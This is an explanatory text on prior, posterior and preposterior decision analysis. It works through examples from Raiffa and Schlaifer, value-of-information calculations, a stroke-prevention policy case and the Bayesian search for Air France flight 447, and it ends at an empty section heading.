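# Prior and posterior decision analysis: when new observations change the best action

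## Prior, posterior and preposterior analysis

Decision theory studies how to choose among options whose results depend on something the chooser does not know. Often the chooser can learn more before choosing, which may change which option is best. For example, a manufacturer about to install a component in a complicated electronic system can adjust it by hand first, at extra expense, or leave it as it is. There is a 70 per cent probability that the component is fine, but installing one that needed adjustment would be bad enough that adjusting is narrowly the better choice. If a test then gives a favourable result, the probability that the component is fine rises to 89 per cent, and leaving it alone becomes the better choice.

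*Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (Raiffa and Schlaifer, 1961), which later writers still cite as the source for this subject, works through this example. The manufacturer uses prior analysis to choose an action without a test, posterior analysis to choose one after seeing the test result, and preposterior analysis to decide whether to run the test at all. Preposterior analysis considers, before the test, what the manufacturer would believe and do after each possible result.

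### What a decision problem consists of

An action, $a$ (an "act" in older texts), is one of the options open to the decision maker: adjust or leave a component, adopt or refuse a production process, strengthen or leave a beam. A parameter, $\theta$, is an unknown fixed quantity that affects the result of an action, such as the condition of the component or the strength of the beam. The payoff, $u(a,\theta)$, is the value to the decision maker of taking action $a$ when the parameter equals $\theta$. Theoretical work usually calls the payoff utility, hence the letter $u$.

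A cost is a negative payoff, so minimising expected cost leads to the same action as maximising expected payoff. Engineers often work in costs. For example, *The Last Expectation* (Friedli, Papaioannou and Straub, 2026) defines the expected cost of an action as its price plus the cost of a failure times the probability of failure under that action, and looks for the action with the smallest total.

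The prior distribution, $p(\theta)$, gives a probability to each parameter value before the observation in question. The observation itself is $z$, and its likelihood, $p(z \mid \theta)$, is the probability of that observation for each possible parameter value. For the component, Raiffa and Schlaifer supply these figures, with the payoffs on an arbitrary scale and the cost of the test left out for the moment:

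| | Component is fine | Component needs adjusting |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Payoff of leaving it | 100 | 36 |
| Payoff of adjusting it | 82 | 82 |
| Probability of a favourable result | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Probability of an unfavourable result | 0.30 | 0.80 |

(The value 0.70 appears twice in the first column by coincidence.) The likelihoods of a favourable result are 0.70 and 0.20, which need not add up to one because they are probabilities of the same result under two different assumptions.

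An action's expected payoff is its average payoff over the parameter values, weighted by their probabilities. Under the prior distribution, leaving the component has an expected payoff of 0.70 × 100 + 0.30 × 36 = 80.8, compared with 82 for adjusting it.

Bayes' theorem turns the prior distribution into the posterior distribution, the probabilities of the parameter values after the observation:

$$p(\theta \mid z) = \frac{p(z \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(z)}, \qquad p(z) = \sum_\theta p(z \mid \theta)\,p(\theta).$$

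If the parameter can take any value in a continuous range, integrals replace the sums. For a favourable result, the numerator for "fine" is 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49 and the numerator for "needs adjusting" is 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06. Their sum, 0.55, is the overall probability of a favourable result, and 0.49/0.55 gives the 89 per cent in the opening example. An unfavourable result has a probability of 0.45 and lowers the probability that the component is fine to 47 per cent.

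Raiffa and Schlaifer begin their book with a list of what a decision maker has to specify before any of this can start:

1. the actions $a$ under comparison;
2. the parameter values $\theta$ that the decision maker thinks possible;
3. the experiments $e$ that could supply more information, including the dummy experiment of observing nothing;
4. the possible outcomes $z$ of those experiments;
5. a payoff $u(e,z,a,\theta)$ for every combination of experiment, outcome, action and parameter value;
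6. for each experiment, a joint probability for every pair of $\theta$ and $z$.

The formal analysis compares only a few serious candidate actions. Raiffa and Schlaifer assume that the decision maker has already used intuition to rule out most conceivable actions, and they think it hopeless to look for the best of all possible ones.

The joint probabilities usually come from multiplying a prior distribution by a likelihood, as in the component example, because people's experience tends to come in that form. A long record made under constant conditions may instead supply the joint probabilities directly. Sometimes the best records cover how often each outcome occurs and what then proved to be true, so the decision maker already has the posterior probabilities and does not need Bayes' theorem to find them. For that reason Raiffa and Schlaifer considered "Bayesian" a misleading label for their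 approach, though they sometimes used it because they had no better one.

### The three formulas

Write $\max_a$ for "the largest value over all the actions". Then:

| Analysis | Situation | Best expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | No further observation will come before the choice | $V_0 = \max_a \sum_\theta u(a,\theta)\,p(\theta)$ |
| Posterior | The observation $z$ is in hand | $V(z) = \max_a \sum_\theta u(a,\theta)\,p(\theta \mid z)$ |
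| Preposterior | An observation is possible but nobody has made it yet | $V_1 = \sum_z p(z)\,V(z)$ |

Prior and posterior analysis both choose the action with the highest expected utility. Preposterior analysis repeats the posterior calculation for every possible result $z$ and averages the maxima, weighting each by the probability of that result. The maximum is taken inside the average because the decision maker will know $z$ before choosing and can choose a different action for each result.

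For the component, $V_0$ is 82, the expected payoff from adjusting it. After a favourable result, leaving it has an expected payoff of 93.0 and adjusting it still has 82, so the best action changes and $V(z)$ is 93.0. After an unfavourable result, the expected payoff from leaving it falls to 65.9, so adjusting remains best and $V(z)$ is 82. The average of $V(z)$ is 0.55 × 93.0 + 0.45 × 82, or about 88.1, so a free test would be worth about 6 units to the manufacturer. Calculated this way, the value of a free observation is never negative.

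The whole gain comes from the favourable result. Friedli and colleagues show this more generally in their formula for the value of a measurement. For each possible result, they take the expected cost of the action that was best beforehand, subtract the lowest expected cost now available, and average the differences. The difference is zero whenever the earlier choice is still the best one.

When the cost of Raiffa and Schlaifer's test is included, leaving a sound component after a favourable result has a payoff of 94 instead of 100, and leaving a faulty one has a payoff of 7 instead of 36. The best expected payoff becomes 85 after a favourable result and 65 after an unfavourable one, which average to 76. Adjusting the component without testing has an expected payoff of 82, so the manufacturer should do that, even though the test result would have determined the best action. When an observation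 has a fixed cost $c$ on the same scale as the payoffs, the comparison is simpler, and observing is worthwhile if $V_1 - c$ is greater than $V_0$. The cost of Raiffa and Schlaifer's test varies with the action and the outcome, which is why $e$ and $z$ appear in the payoff in the list above.

With two actions and two test results, all this can be calculated by hand, but in engineering problems the outer average is hard to compute. Friedli and colleagues call it the last expectation and point out that every possible measurement requires its own search for the best action, often with a computationally demanding reliability calculation inside it. Drawing possible measurements at random works poorly when those that would change the decision are rare, because most draws then contribute nothing.

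### One calculation under two distributions

The formulas for $V_0$ and $V(z)$ differ only in the probabilities. Both average the same payoffs and maximise over the same actions. The only extra step in computing $V(z)$ is applying Bayes' theorem to get the posterior probabilities.

"Prior" is therefore a relative word. Raiffa and Schlaifer define the prior distribution as the one the decision maker assigns before knowing the outcome of a particular experiment. It may already rest on substantial evidence, such as years of inspection records for the quality of a batch of goods. The 0.89 is a posterior probability with respect to the favourable test, and it would be the prior probability for a second test. A person can also consider posteriors before settling on a prior. Raiffa and Schlaifer recommend checking a prior distribution by imagining a sample, working out the posterior it would lead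 to, and asking whether one would believe that posterior. They reject the complaint that this violates the logic of Bayes' theorem, because they think it takes the words "prior" and "posterior" too literally.

Posterior analysis also requires less information than preposterior analysis, because the decision maker needs the likelihood of the observed result but not of the other possible results. Raiffa illustrated this with a run of nine failures followed by one success. If $p$ is the chance of success, the likelihood of that sequence is $(1-p)^9 p$, whether the experimenter had planned ten trials or had planned to stop at the first success. The posterior distribution is therefore the same in both cases. A preposterior analysis has to treat the two plans differently, because before the trials begin they have different possible outcomes and perhaps different costs.

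### Where the method and its names come from

In the 1940s, Abraham Wald, a statistician at Columbia University, had recast statistics as a problem of choosing decision rules. Raiffa, who lectured on Wald's book as a young mathematician, described its limits in an interview published in *The Early Statistical Years* (Fienberg, 2008). The book was full of Bayesian rules, which are best under some prior distribution, but Wald used them only to eliminate rules that nobody should consider. He did not use a person's own probabilities to choose among the rest. Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) justified doing so, and Raiffa and Schlaifer refer their readers to it for the argument. They take the numerical probabilities and utilities as given and concentrate on the techniques.

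Robert Schlaifer trained as a classical Greek scholar. According to Raiffa (2002), in *Decision Analysis*, he had to teach statistics at Harvard Business School because its only statistician had retired. He read the standard authors, decided that they did not help managers act under uncertainty, and worked out his own version of decision theory based on managers' judgments of probability. Raiffa joined him in 1957 and taught him the mathematics he lacked.

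Raiffa and Schlaifer's book uses "terminal analysis" for the choice of an action after an experiment and "preposterior analysis" for the choice of the experiment. Terminal analysis explicitly includes the case of no experiment, so it covers what others now call prior analysis and posterior analysis. Raiffa credited Schlaifer with the word "pre-posterior", which originally described the distribution of a posterior mean before it is known. Their students turned it into "preposterous", and the two men printed the joke in the book as a technical term.

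The older statistical approach compared complete strategies, each a rule that fixes an action for every possible observation. Raiffa and Schlaifer proved that the best such strategy prescribes the same actions as their own method, which chooses the best action for each observation separately. Their method is more practical for someone who already has the data, because that person can ignore all the observations that did not occur.

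Engineers kept the term "preposterior" but divided "terminal" analysis into prior and posterior analysis. *Risk assessment and decision making in civil engineering* (Faber, 2002) describes prior, posterior and pre-posterior decision analysis, and notes that posterior analysis has in principle the same form as prior analysis. Faber uses "posterior" more loosely than most, to cover changes in probabilities or consequences that come from new information as well as those that come from measures taken to reduce the risk. These are better kept separate, because measuring a beam changes what the engineer believes about it, while strengthening it is an action whose effect belongs in the payoffs.

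*Monitoring-Supported Value Generation for Managing Structures and Infrastructure Systems* (Kamariotis, Chatzi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes prior from posterior decision analysis in structural health monitoring, the use of sensors to follow the condition of bridges and similar structures. A prior decision analysis averages the payoff of a maintenance strategy over the prior distribution, ignoring the sensor data, while a posterior decision analysis averages it over the distribution updated with those data. The search for the best strategy is otherwise the same. Similar vocabulary appears in energy planning, where *The value of hedging against energy storage uncertainties when designing energy parks* (2025) uses the terms "Prior Decision Problem" and "Pre-Posterior Decision Problem".

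### Which analysis to use

Prior analysis is for a decision maker who must act now, with no prospect of further data. Posterior analysis is for one who already has new data. What the data cost is irrelevant by then, because that money is gone whichever action they take. Preposterior analysis is for one who is deciding whether to pay for new data.

Posterior and preposterior analysis differ in what is still open to choice. In *Classes of decision analysis*, a factsheet for structural engineers, Xing, Caspeele and Val reserve posterior analysis for cases where inspection results arrive but the decision to inspect was never part of the problem. As Kamariotis and colleagues observe, sensor data exist only after someone has installed the sensors, so an owner deciding whether to install them has to simulate the data first. Faber similarly holds that design, repair and strengthening need only prior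 or posterior analysis, while planning inspections, site investigations or monitoring requires preposterior analysis. He thought risk assessments had "grossly overlooked" preposterior analysis up to then.

The prior distribution also matters to different degrees in these analyses. After a large sample, quite different priors often lead to nearly the same posterior distribution and the same action, but Raiffa and Schlaifer show that this does not always happen. For an unknown success rate, priors that lead to similar posteriors after a mixture of successes and failures can lead to very different ones after failures only. Before the sample, there are no data to reduce the prior's influence. Raiffa and Schlaifer insist that when at most one sample will be taken, whether to take it and how large to make it always depend critically on the prior, even if the decision maker wishes the prior rested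 on more evidence.

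## Choosing an action on the prior

Prior analysis takes six steps:

1. List the actions worth comparing.
2. Write the payoff of each action as a function of the parameter.
3. State a prior distribution for the parameter.
4. Compute the expected payoff of each action and choose the highest.
5. Find the break-even point, where two actions have equal expected payoff.
6. Measure what a wrong choice would cost.

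A firm can adopt a new production process or refuse it and keep the present one. The parameter θ is the total net gain, in thousands of euros, from adopting instead of refusing, so the gain from refusing is 0. The firm's prior distribution for θ is normal (a bell curve), with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 50. Its best guess is therefore a gain of 20,000 euros, but a loss is quite possible.

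### Actions and payoffs

Refusing pays 0 because the firm measures both payoffs from its present position. Subtracting the same amount from every payoff does not change which action is best, so the firm can use any convenient baseline.

In many problems the parameter is a physical quantity, and the payoff takes some working out. Raiffa and Schlaifer describe a manufacturer who could treat raw material so that each batch yields more of a chemical. Suppose that there are $N$ batches, the chemical sells for $s$ a unit, the equipment costs $B$ and the treatment costs $b$ per batch. If the present yield is $\mu_0$ and the unknown yield after treatment is $\mu$, treating pays $Ns\mu - Nb - B$ and not treating pays $Ns\mu_0$. The two are equal when

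$$\mu = \mu_0 + \frac{Nb + B}{Ns},$$

which is the present yield plus just enough extra to pay for the treatment.

Payoffs can also be in units other than money. In one of Raiffa and Schlaifer's examples, a clinic director compares two drugs by the number of patients cured. Health economists put costs and health on one scale by assigning a money value to a unit of health. NICE, which advises the British health service, values a year of life in full health at about £20,000 to £30,000.

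Writing the payoffs down sometimes shortens the list of actions. Another of Raiffa and Schlaifer's examples is a lot of 1,000 pieces, of which an unknown fraction $p$ is defective. The manufacturer can screen out the defective pieces, or put the lot through a tumbling operation that removes a fifth of them, or do both or neither:

| Action | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Accept the lot as it is | −1000p |
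| Tumble, then accept | −10 − 800p |
| Screen | −20 − 400p |
| Tumble, then screen | −30 − 320p |

Accepting the lot is best if $p$ is below 0.033, screening is best between 0.033 and 0.125, and tumbling and then screening is best above 0.125. Tumbling and then accepting is never best, so the manufacturer can drop it before stating a prior. This works because the payoffs are linear in $p$, so each action's expected payoff equals its payoff at the mean of $p$. If the payoffs were not linear, an action that is second best at every value of $p$ could still have the highest expected payoff.

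### Where the prior comes from

The review *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions* (2021) groups the methods into questioning experts, showing experts graphs to compare with what they know, and using past research.

A prior is easiest to choose from a long record of the parameter's past values, such as the fraction defective in each earlier lot. If the process behind those values is stable, Raiffa and Schlaifer think most reasonable people would match the prior to the historical frequencies. In their experience, the method of fitting a curve to the record hardly ever affects the decision.

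Earlier studies need more care, because they usually measured something slightly different. Trial statisticians often use a meta-analytic-predictive prior, one of the methods in *bayprior* (2026), a package for building and checking priors. They pool the earlier trials, estimate how much the true effect varies between trials, and include that variation in the prior for the new trial. In *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021) use a hypothetical case to show how much the variation can matter. They predict how many strokes a clean-air policy would avert in one area, using published estimates from six other areas. The standard deviation of the prediction is 669 strokes when the six areas differ widely and 247 when they are similar. If the only estimate comes from a different place, they add a term for its possible bias and set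 the term's size by judgement. For instance, they might be 90 per cent sure that the true value is no more than 20 per cent above the published one.

For a one-off decision like the production process, the prior may have to come mostly from expert judgement. Raiffa and Schlaifer would ask the manager for a best guess, then whether the uncertainty is about the same on both sides of it, and then for an interval around it such that the manager would be equally willing to bet that the true value lies inside or outside. A manager who answers "20", "yes" and "from −14 to 54" has described the firm's prior, since a normal distribution has half its probability within 0.67 standard deviations of the mean. The analyst can then point out that these answers also imply a probability of 0.08 for a loss of more than 50 and 0.05 for a gain of more than 100. If the manager finds either figure absurd, the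 prior needs changing.

Experts tend to be overconfident and to anchor on whatever figure they already have in mind. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026), which discusses draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, describes protocols meant to reduce both problems. In Delphi-style elicitation, experts give their judgements, see an anonymous summary of everyone's, and revise their own over several rounds. In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), experts give probability judgements as a group.

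The analyst may still have to combine several distributions into one. Averaging them preserves disagreement, so two experts with very different expectations produce a wide prior with two peaks. Averaging their logarithms instead favours values that both experts find plausible. *bayprior* offers both methods and a measure of how much the experts agree. Language models can stand in for experts on familiar topics but perform poorly on specialised health data, according to *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026).

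Raiffa and Schlaifer argue that no prior is neutral in the sense of favouring no value, even for a decision maker with very little information, because a prior that is vague about one quantity can be very definite about another. For example, an extremely broad normal prior for a mean $\mu$ implies near certainty that $1/\mu$ is close to zero.

### Checking a prior by the data it predicts

Experts often find it easier to judge data than parameters. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) gives this as one reason for prior predictive checks, which test a prior by simulating data from it. In the procedure described in *Toward a principled Bayesian workflow in cognitive science* (2019), the analyst draws a parameter value from the prior, simulates a data set using that value, and repeats this many times. The analyst also decides which data would be surprisingly extreme, and adjusts the prior or the model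 if the simulations produce too many of those. *PriorWeaver* (2025) gives the example of an income model whose simulated data include negative incomes or an absurdly high average. These checks use no real observations, so all the observations can still be used to update the prior.

The firm's prior for the new process gives a 95 per cent probability that the gain is between −78 and 118, and measurements of it would be at least as spread out. If no change of equipment has ever moved the firm's profits by more than 40, the prior is too wide.

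Raiffa and Schlaifer's check with imaginary samples tests how firmly someone holds a prior. In their example, a bettor gives the Democrats a three-in-four chance of winning more than half the vote, and thinks their share is as likely to be above 53 per cent as below it. A smooth distribution that fits those answers has a standard deviation of less than 0.05. If only 45 people in a sample of 100 then said they would vote Democratic, updating the fitted prior would still give the Democrats a 43 per cent chance. (Raiffa and Schlaifer print 60 per cent, but their own figures give 43.) If the bettor would instead offer three to one against the Democrats after seeing that sample, the original distribution was too narrow. A distribution that fits both the first bet and the reaction to the sample has a standard deviation of 0.12.

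### Averages in a nonlinear payoff

Putting the best estimate of the parameter into the payoff formula, instead of averaging the payoff over the prior, can lead to the wrong action when the payoff is not linear in the parameter. It does no harm in the process example, where the payoff of adopting is θ itself and averages 20 however wide the prior is.

Raiffa and Schlaifer mention a manufacturer who needs a fixed number of good pieces and scraps the defective ones. If a fraction $p$ is defective, each good piece requires making $1/(1-p)$ pieces on average. Suppose that the old method gives 28 per cent defective, and that a new one, at the same cost per piece, is equally likely to give 5 or 45 per cent. To get 1,000 good pieces, the manufacturer would have to make 1,389 by the old method and either 1,053 or 1,818 by the new one, which average 1,435. The old method is therefore better, even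 though the new one has a lower average defect rate, 25 per cent. Using that average in the formula would give only 1,333 pieces for the new method, because it ignores that a 45 per cent rate adds more pieces to this figure than a 5 per cent rate saves.

The remedy is to average the payoffs themselves. Raiffa and Schlaifer also suggest changing the parameter, where possible, to one in which the payoff is linear. Here that would be the number of pieces per good piece, whose mean is enough to choose the action.

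### Adopting the process

Adopting the process has an expected payoff of 20 and refusing it has an expected payoff of 0, so the firm should adopt. Because the payoffs are linear in θ and break even at θ = 0, the firm should adopt whenever the prior mean is above 0, however large the standard deviation is.

Adopting is the wrong choice if θ turns out to be negative, which has a probability of 0.34 because zero is 0.4 standard deviations below the mean. Refusing is more likely to be wrong, with a probability of 0.66, although many people would hesitate to adopt with a 0.34 chance of error, and a mean so close to zero would not be significant in a conventional statistical test. *A new approach for sample size calculation in cost-effectiveness studies* likewise argues that choices between medical treatments should depend only on the mean net benefits, whether or not the difference is statistically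 significant.

The best action can be one that will probably turn out to be unnecessary. In an exercise from the lecture notes *The value of information*, protecting against bad weather costs 3.5, and bad weather without protection costs 10. If the probability of bad weather is 0.4, going without protection has an expected cost of 4, so protecting is better, although there is a 60 per cent chance that it won't be needed. The two actions have the same expected cost when the probability is 3.5/10, or 0.35.

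### What a wrong choice costs

The probability of a mistake leaves out its size. The opportunity loss of an action is the difference between its payoff and the payoff of the action that would have been best in hindsight:

$$l(a,\theta) = \max_{a'} u(a',\theta) - u(a,\theta).$$

If the firm adopts and θ turns out to be −30, the opportunity loss is 30, because refusing would have paid 0. If θ turns out to be positive, the opportunity loss of adopting is 0. Averaging over the prior gives the expected opportunity loss:

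| | Adopt | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Expected payoff | 20 | 0 |
| Probability of being the wrong action | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Expected opportunity loss | 11.5 | 31.5 |

The two expected losses differ by 20, as the expected payoffs do, because the first term in the formula is the same for every action. The action with the smallest expected opportunity loss is therefore always the one with the highest expected payoff. Raiffa and Schlaifer point out that the losses can be easier to estimate. A shop deciding how much to stock may not know its full profit, because it cannot tell what share of its ordering and bookkeeping costs belongs to one order. If those costs are the same whatever the quantity, they cancel out of the opportunity loss.

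The expected value of perfect information is the expected gain from learning θ exactly before choosing. With that information, the firm would adopt when θ is positive and refuse when it is negative, and its expected payoff would be 31.5. Without it, the expected payoff is 20. The difference of 11.5 is also the expected opportunity loss of adopting, because perfect information helps only when it reverses the choice, and the gain is then the loss the firm avoids.

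For two actions with straight-line payoffs and a normal prior with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the value is

$$\text{EVPI} = k\,\sigma\,[\varphi(u) - u\,(1-\Phi(u))], \qquad u = \frac{|m-\theta_b|}{\sigma}.$$

Here $\theta_b$ is the break-even point, $k$ is the difference between the slopes of the two payoffs, and $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. For the process, $k$ is 1 and $u$ is 0.4, so the bracket is 0.230, and multiplying by 50 gives 11.5. The bracket is called the unit normal loss integral. Lee, Gustafson and Sadatsafavi (2023), in *Closed-Form Solution of the Unit Normal Loss Integral in 2 Dimensions*, credit Raiffa and Schlaifer with discussing it first.

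Perfect information is worth most when the actions' expected payoffs are closest. If the prior mean were 0 instead of 20, it would be worth 19.9. Its value also depends heavily on the standard deviation, which does not affect the choice of action. If the firm's experts were overconfident and gave a standard deviation of 25, the firm would still adopt but would value perfect information at only 3.0.

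No study of θ can be worth more than perfect information. Someone who knew θ could simulate the study's results and act on them, and so could do at least as well as someone who had only the study. The firm should therefore pay no more than 11.5 for any study of θ.

### A policy to prevent strokes

Jackson and colleagues analyse a larger case, a policy that would halve fine-particle pollution from transport in a population with 18,530 strokes a year. The uncertain inputs are the share of the pollution that comes from transport, the background concentration, and the curve relating concentration to stroke risk. The decision maker will adopt the policy if it is expected to avert at least 500 strokes a year, a threshold that allows for its costs and harms. If $Y$ is the number of strokes averted a year, the net benefit is $Y - 500$ for adopting the policy and 0 for doing nothing.

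The calculation draws many random values of the inputs from their prior distributions and computes $Y$ for each draw. The average is 375, with a 95 per cent interval from about 120 to 800. Because the average is below the threshold of 500, the best action is to do nothing. Putting the median of each input into the model instead gives 329, which leads to the same action. With a threshold of 350, however, using the medians would have led to rejecting a policy that the full calculation accepts.

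Doing nothing is a mistake in the draws where $Y$ is above 500, and the opportunity loss is then $Y - 500$. Averaged over all the draws, this comes to 31 strokes, which is the expected value of perfect information. Jackson and colleagues also work out the value of learning each input exactly while the others remain uncertain:

| What the decision maker learns | Value in strokes averted |
|---|---|
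| All the inputs | 31 |
| Transport's share of the pollution | 14 |
| The curve relating pollution to stroke risk | 5 |
| The background concentration | less than 1 |

Each figure is the maximum value of research on that input alone, so a study of background concentrations would be almost worthless for this decision. The separate values add up to less than 31 because learning one input is less likely than learning all of them to raise the expected number of strokes averted above 500.

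These caps cover only the uncertainty that the model includes. The example assumes that the policy would halve transport pollution, and Jackson and colleagues note that a model for practical use would have to allow for a smaller reduction.

### When the work can stop here

If the firm can't get data before the decision is due, it should adopt the process, which has the highest expected payoff under the prior. It should also adopt without further study if the cheapest study costs more than 11,500 euros. If a cheaper study exists, whether to buy it depends on how much it would reveal.

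The cap takes much less work to calculate than the value of a particular study, so analysts often start with it. Raiffa and Schlaifer use it to limit the sample sizes they need to consider. In *A Pragmatic Bayesian Adaptive Trial Design Based on the Value of Information*, researchers recalculate the net benefit of perfect information at each interim analysis of a clinical trial. If that net benefit is too low, they can stop the trial without calculating the value of data from the next batch of patients.

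When a decision affects many people, the value per person has to be multiplied by the number of people before it can be compared with the cost of a study. *Cost-Effectiveness of App-Guided Self-Management for Posttraumatic Stress*, a Swedish evaluation, assumes 988 users a year for five years. *Modelling the cost-effectiveness of interventions to treat or prevent neuropathic ulcers*, which covers ulcers caused by leprosy, gives the value per 1,000 patients.

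The cap depends on the prior, so an overconfident prior can make it too low. The firm with overconfident experts would set the cap at 3,000 euros and reject a 5,000-euro trial outright, although the trial is worth considering under the wider prior.

Acting on the prior can also cut off later evidence. Raiffa and Schlaifer's clinic director runs the only clinic investigating a new drug, and the prior mean of its cure rate is below the known rate of the old one. Prior analysis favours the old drug, but if the director drops the new one, nobody will find out whether it is better. The expected opportunity loss here is the average number of cures that patients would lose because the new drug was dropped, and the director can weigh it against the cost of further testing.

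## Updating the model with observations

Before it decides, the firm makes four test runs of the new production process. Each run gives an estimate of the gain θ, but a rough one, because a few days of production are a noisy guide to the total gain. To update its prior distribution, the firm takes three steps:

1. Write the likelihood of the test results.
2. Apply Bayes' theorem to get the posterior distribution.
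3. Check whether the results are ones that the prior and the likelihood made plausible.

### Writing the likelihood

A likelihood is a model of how the observation comes about. For a measurement, the usual model is the true value plus a random error. Here each run gives θ plus a normal error with a standard deviation of 100 (in thousands of euros). If the four errors are independent, the average of the runs, $x$, has a standard error of 100/√4 = 50. The firm can then update using only $x$, because it leads to the same posterior distribution as the four separate results. Raiffa and Schlaifer call such a summary a sufficient statistic.

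Inspections need a different likelihood, because an inspector can overlook a defect. If an inspection finds an existing crack 80 per cent of the time and never raises a false alarm, a clean report has a probability of 0.2 when there is a crack and 1 when there is none. A clean report therefore makes a crack less likely but does not rule it out. For structural monitoring, Kamariotis and colleagues mention probability-of-detection curves as a source of such likelihoods.

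The search for Air France flight 447, which disappeared over the Atlantic in June 2009, was an update on missed detections. After several failed searches, the French investigators asked for a map of where the wreck was likely to be. Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014), in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, describe how they made it. They drew 75,000 random points from their prior distribution for the position of the wreck and gave each the same weight. For each failed search, they multiplied the weight $w_n$ of each point by the probability that the search would have missed a wreck there, and rescaled:

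$$\tilde w_n = \frac{(1-p_d(n))\,w_n}{\sum_m (1-p_d(m))\,w_m}.$$

Here $p_d(n)$ is the probability of detecting a wreck at point $n$. For the sonar searches, it is set at 0.9 inside the searched area and 0 outside. An area that held 40 per cent of the probability before an unsuccessful search would hold 0.04/0.64, or about 6 per cent, afterwards.

The detection probabilities depended partly on judgement. Manufacturers' specifications tend to be optimistic, so Stone and colleagues capped every sensor's detection probability at 0.9. They also doubted that an effective surface search would have found no debris for almost six days, so they gave a probability of 0.7 to the search having been ineffective for unknown reasons. This limited how much the failed search could lower the weight of any point.

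The aircraft's two flight recorders each carried a beacon that should have given off sound under water, but ships listened for 31 days and heard nothing. Earlier crashes suggested a 0.8 probability that a beacon survives a crash. Ships within range had a 0.92 probability of hearing at least one beacon if the two survived or failed independently, and 0.72 if they always survived or failed together. Stone and colleagues settled on 0.77.

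Because the analysts doubted the beacons, they also drew a second map on the assumption that both had failed. Searchers found the wreck in 2011 after a week. It lay in an area that the ships had covered thoroughly and that had a high probability on the second map. When investigators tested a recovered beacon with a charged battery, it gave no signal.

Stone and colleagues concluded that they should have treated beacon failure as a second unknown and updated it jointly with the position, a point that *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper* (2014) repeats. A simplified version shows how this works. Suppose that the beacons survive or fail together, and that the ships cover an area with 60 per cent of the probability. A sonar search then covers everywhere else and also finds nothing:

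| | At the start | After the ships hear nothing | After the sonar finds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wreck is in the area the ships covered | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.81 |
| Both beacons have failed | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.62 |

The best place to search is now the area where the ships already listened, because the most likely explanation for the silence is that the beacons failed.

### The normal case

When the prior and the measurement error are both normal, the update needs only two short formulas. Let the prior have mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and let the observation $x$ have standard error $s$. The prior times the likelihood is then proportional to

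$$\exp\left(-\frac{(\theta-m)^2}{2\sigma^2}-\frac{(x-\theta)^2}{2s^2}\right).$$

The exponent is a quadratic in θ, so the posterior distribution is also normal. Multiplying out the brackets gives θ² a coefficient of $-\tfrac12(1/\sigma^2+1/s^2)$ and θ a coefficient of $m/\sigma^2+x/s^2$. In a normal distribution with mean $m_1$ and variance $v_1$, those coefficients are $-1/(2v_1)$ and $m_1/v_1$. Matching them gives

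$$\frac{1}{v_1}=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}+\frac{1}{s^2},\qquad m_1=\frac{m/\sigma^2+x/s^2}{1/\sigma^2+1/s^2}.$$

The precision of a distribution is one divided by its variance. The posterior precision is the sum of the two precisions, and the posterior mean is the average of $m$ and $x$, weighted by their precisions.

For the production process, the prior and the average of the four runs, x, both have a precision of 1/50², or 0.0004, so they get equal weight. The posterior mean is therefore (20 + x)/2. The posterior precision is 0.0008, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 35.4, compared with 50 before the runs. If the runs average 80, the firm's best guess rises from 20 to 50.

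The firm would get the same result by updating after each run, using each posterior as the next prior. One run has a precision of 0.0001, so the prior has the same weight as four runs. The standard deviation falls from 50 to 44.7 after the first run, and then to 40.8, 37.8 and 35.4 after the next three. Reducing it to 25, half its prior value, would take twelve runs in total.

These standard deviations do not depend on the results of the runs. An appendix to *BAM* (2022) proves that in this model the posterior variance falls with every reading, whatever the reading's value. The firm therefore knows before the first run how uncertain it will be after the fourth, but not what its best guess will be.

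### When an observation raises uncertainty

That property is peculiar to models like the normal one. What holds in general is the law of total variance:

$$\text{Var}(\theta)=\text{E}[\text{Var}(\theta\mid z)]+\text{Var}(\text{E}[\theta\mid z]).$$

The first term on the right is the posterior variance, averaged over the possible results. The second is the variance of the posterior mean, calculated before the observation. Since the second term cannot be negative, the average posterior variance cannot exceed the prior variance. In the process example, the prior variance of 2,500 splits into a posterior variance of 1,250 and a variance of 1,250 for the posterior mean. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) uses the same split to find the distribution of the posterior mean before a signal arrives.

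Suppose the failure rate $p$ of a new component has a beta prior. The density of Beta(a, b) is proportional to $p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}$, and its mean is $a/(a+b)$. A failure has likelihood $p$ and a success has likelihood $1-p$, so a failure adds 1 to $a$ and a success adds 1 to $b$. A single result can raise the variance of the distribution. A prior is conjugate when the posterior has the same form, as it does here. Raiffa and Schlaifer list conjugate priors for the most common likelihoods.

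Suppose the prior is Beta(1, 9), with a mean of 0.1, and the maker tests one component:

| | Probability | Distribution of p | Mean | Standard deviation | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | | Beta(1, 9) | 0.100 | 0.090 | 0.00818 |
| The component fails | 0.1 | Beta(2, 9) | 0.182 | 0.111 | 0.01240 |
| The component works | 0.9 | Beta(1, 10) | 0.091 | 0.083 | 0.00689 |

The prior puts most of its probability on failure rates close to zero. A failure makes those rates less credible and spreads the probability over a wider range, so the standard deviation rises from 0.090 to 0.111. But a failure has a probability of only 0.1. The average posterior variance is 0.1 × 0.01240 + 0.9 × 0.00689 = 0.00744, which is below the prior variance of 0.00818.

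The posterior mean is again a weighted average. With $s$ failures in $n$ tests, it is

$$\frac{n_0}{n_0+n}\,y_0+\frac{n}{n_0+n}\cdot\frac{s}{n},$$

where $y_0$ is the prior mean and $n_0=a+b$ is the strength of the prior, expressed as a number of tests. Beta(1, 9) counts for ten tests, so a single failure moves the mean one eleventh of the way from 0.1 to 1.

### What more data cannot reduce

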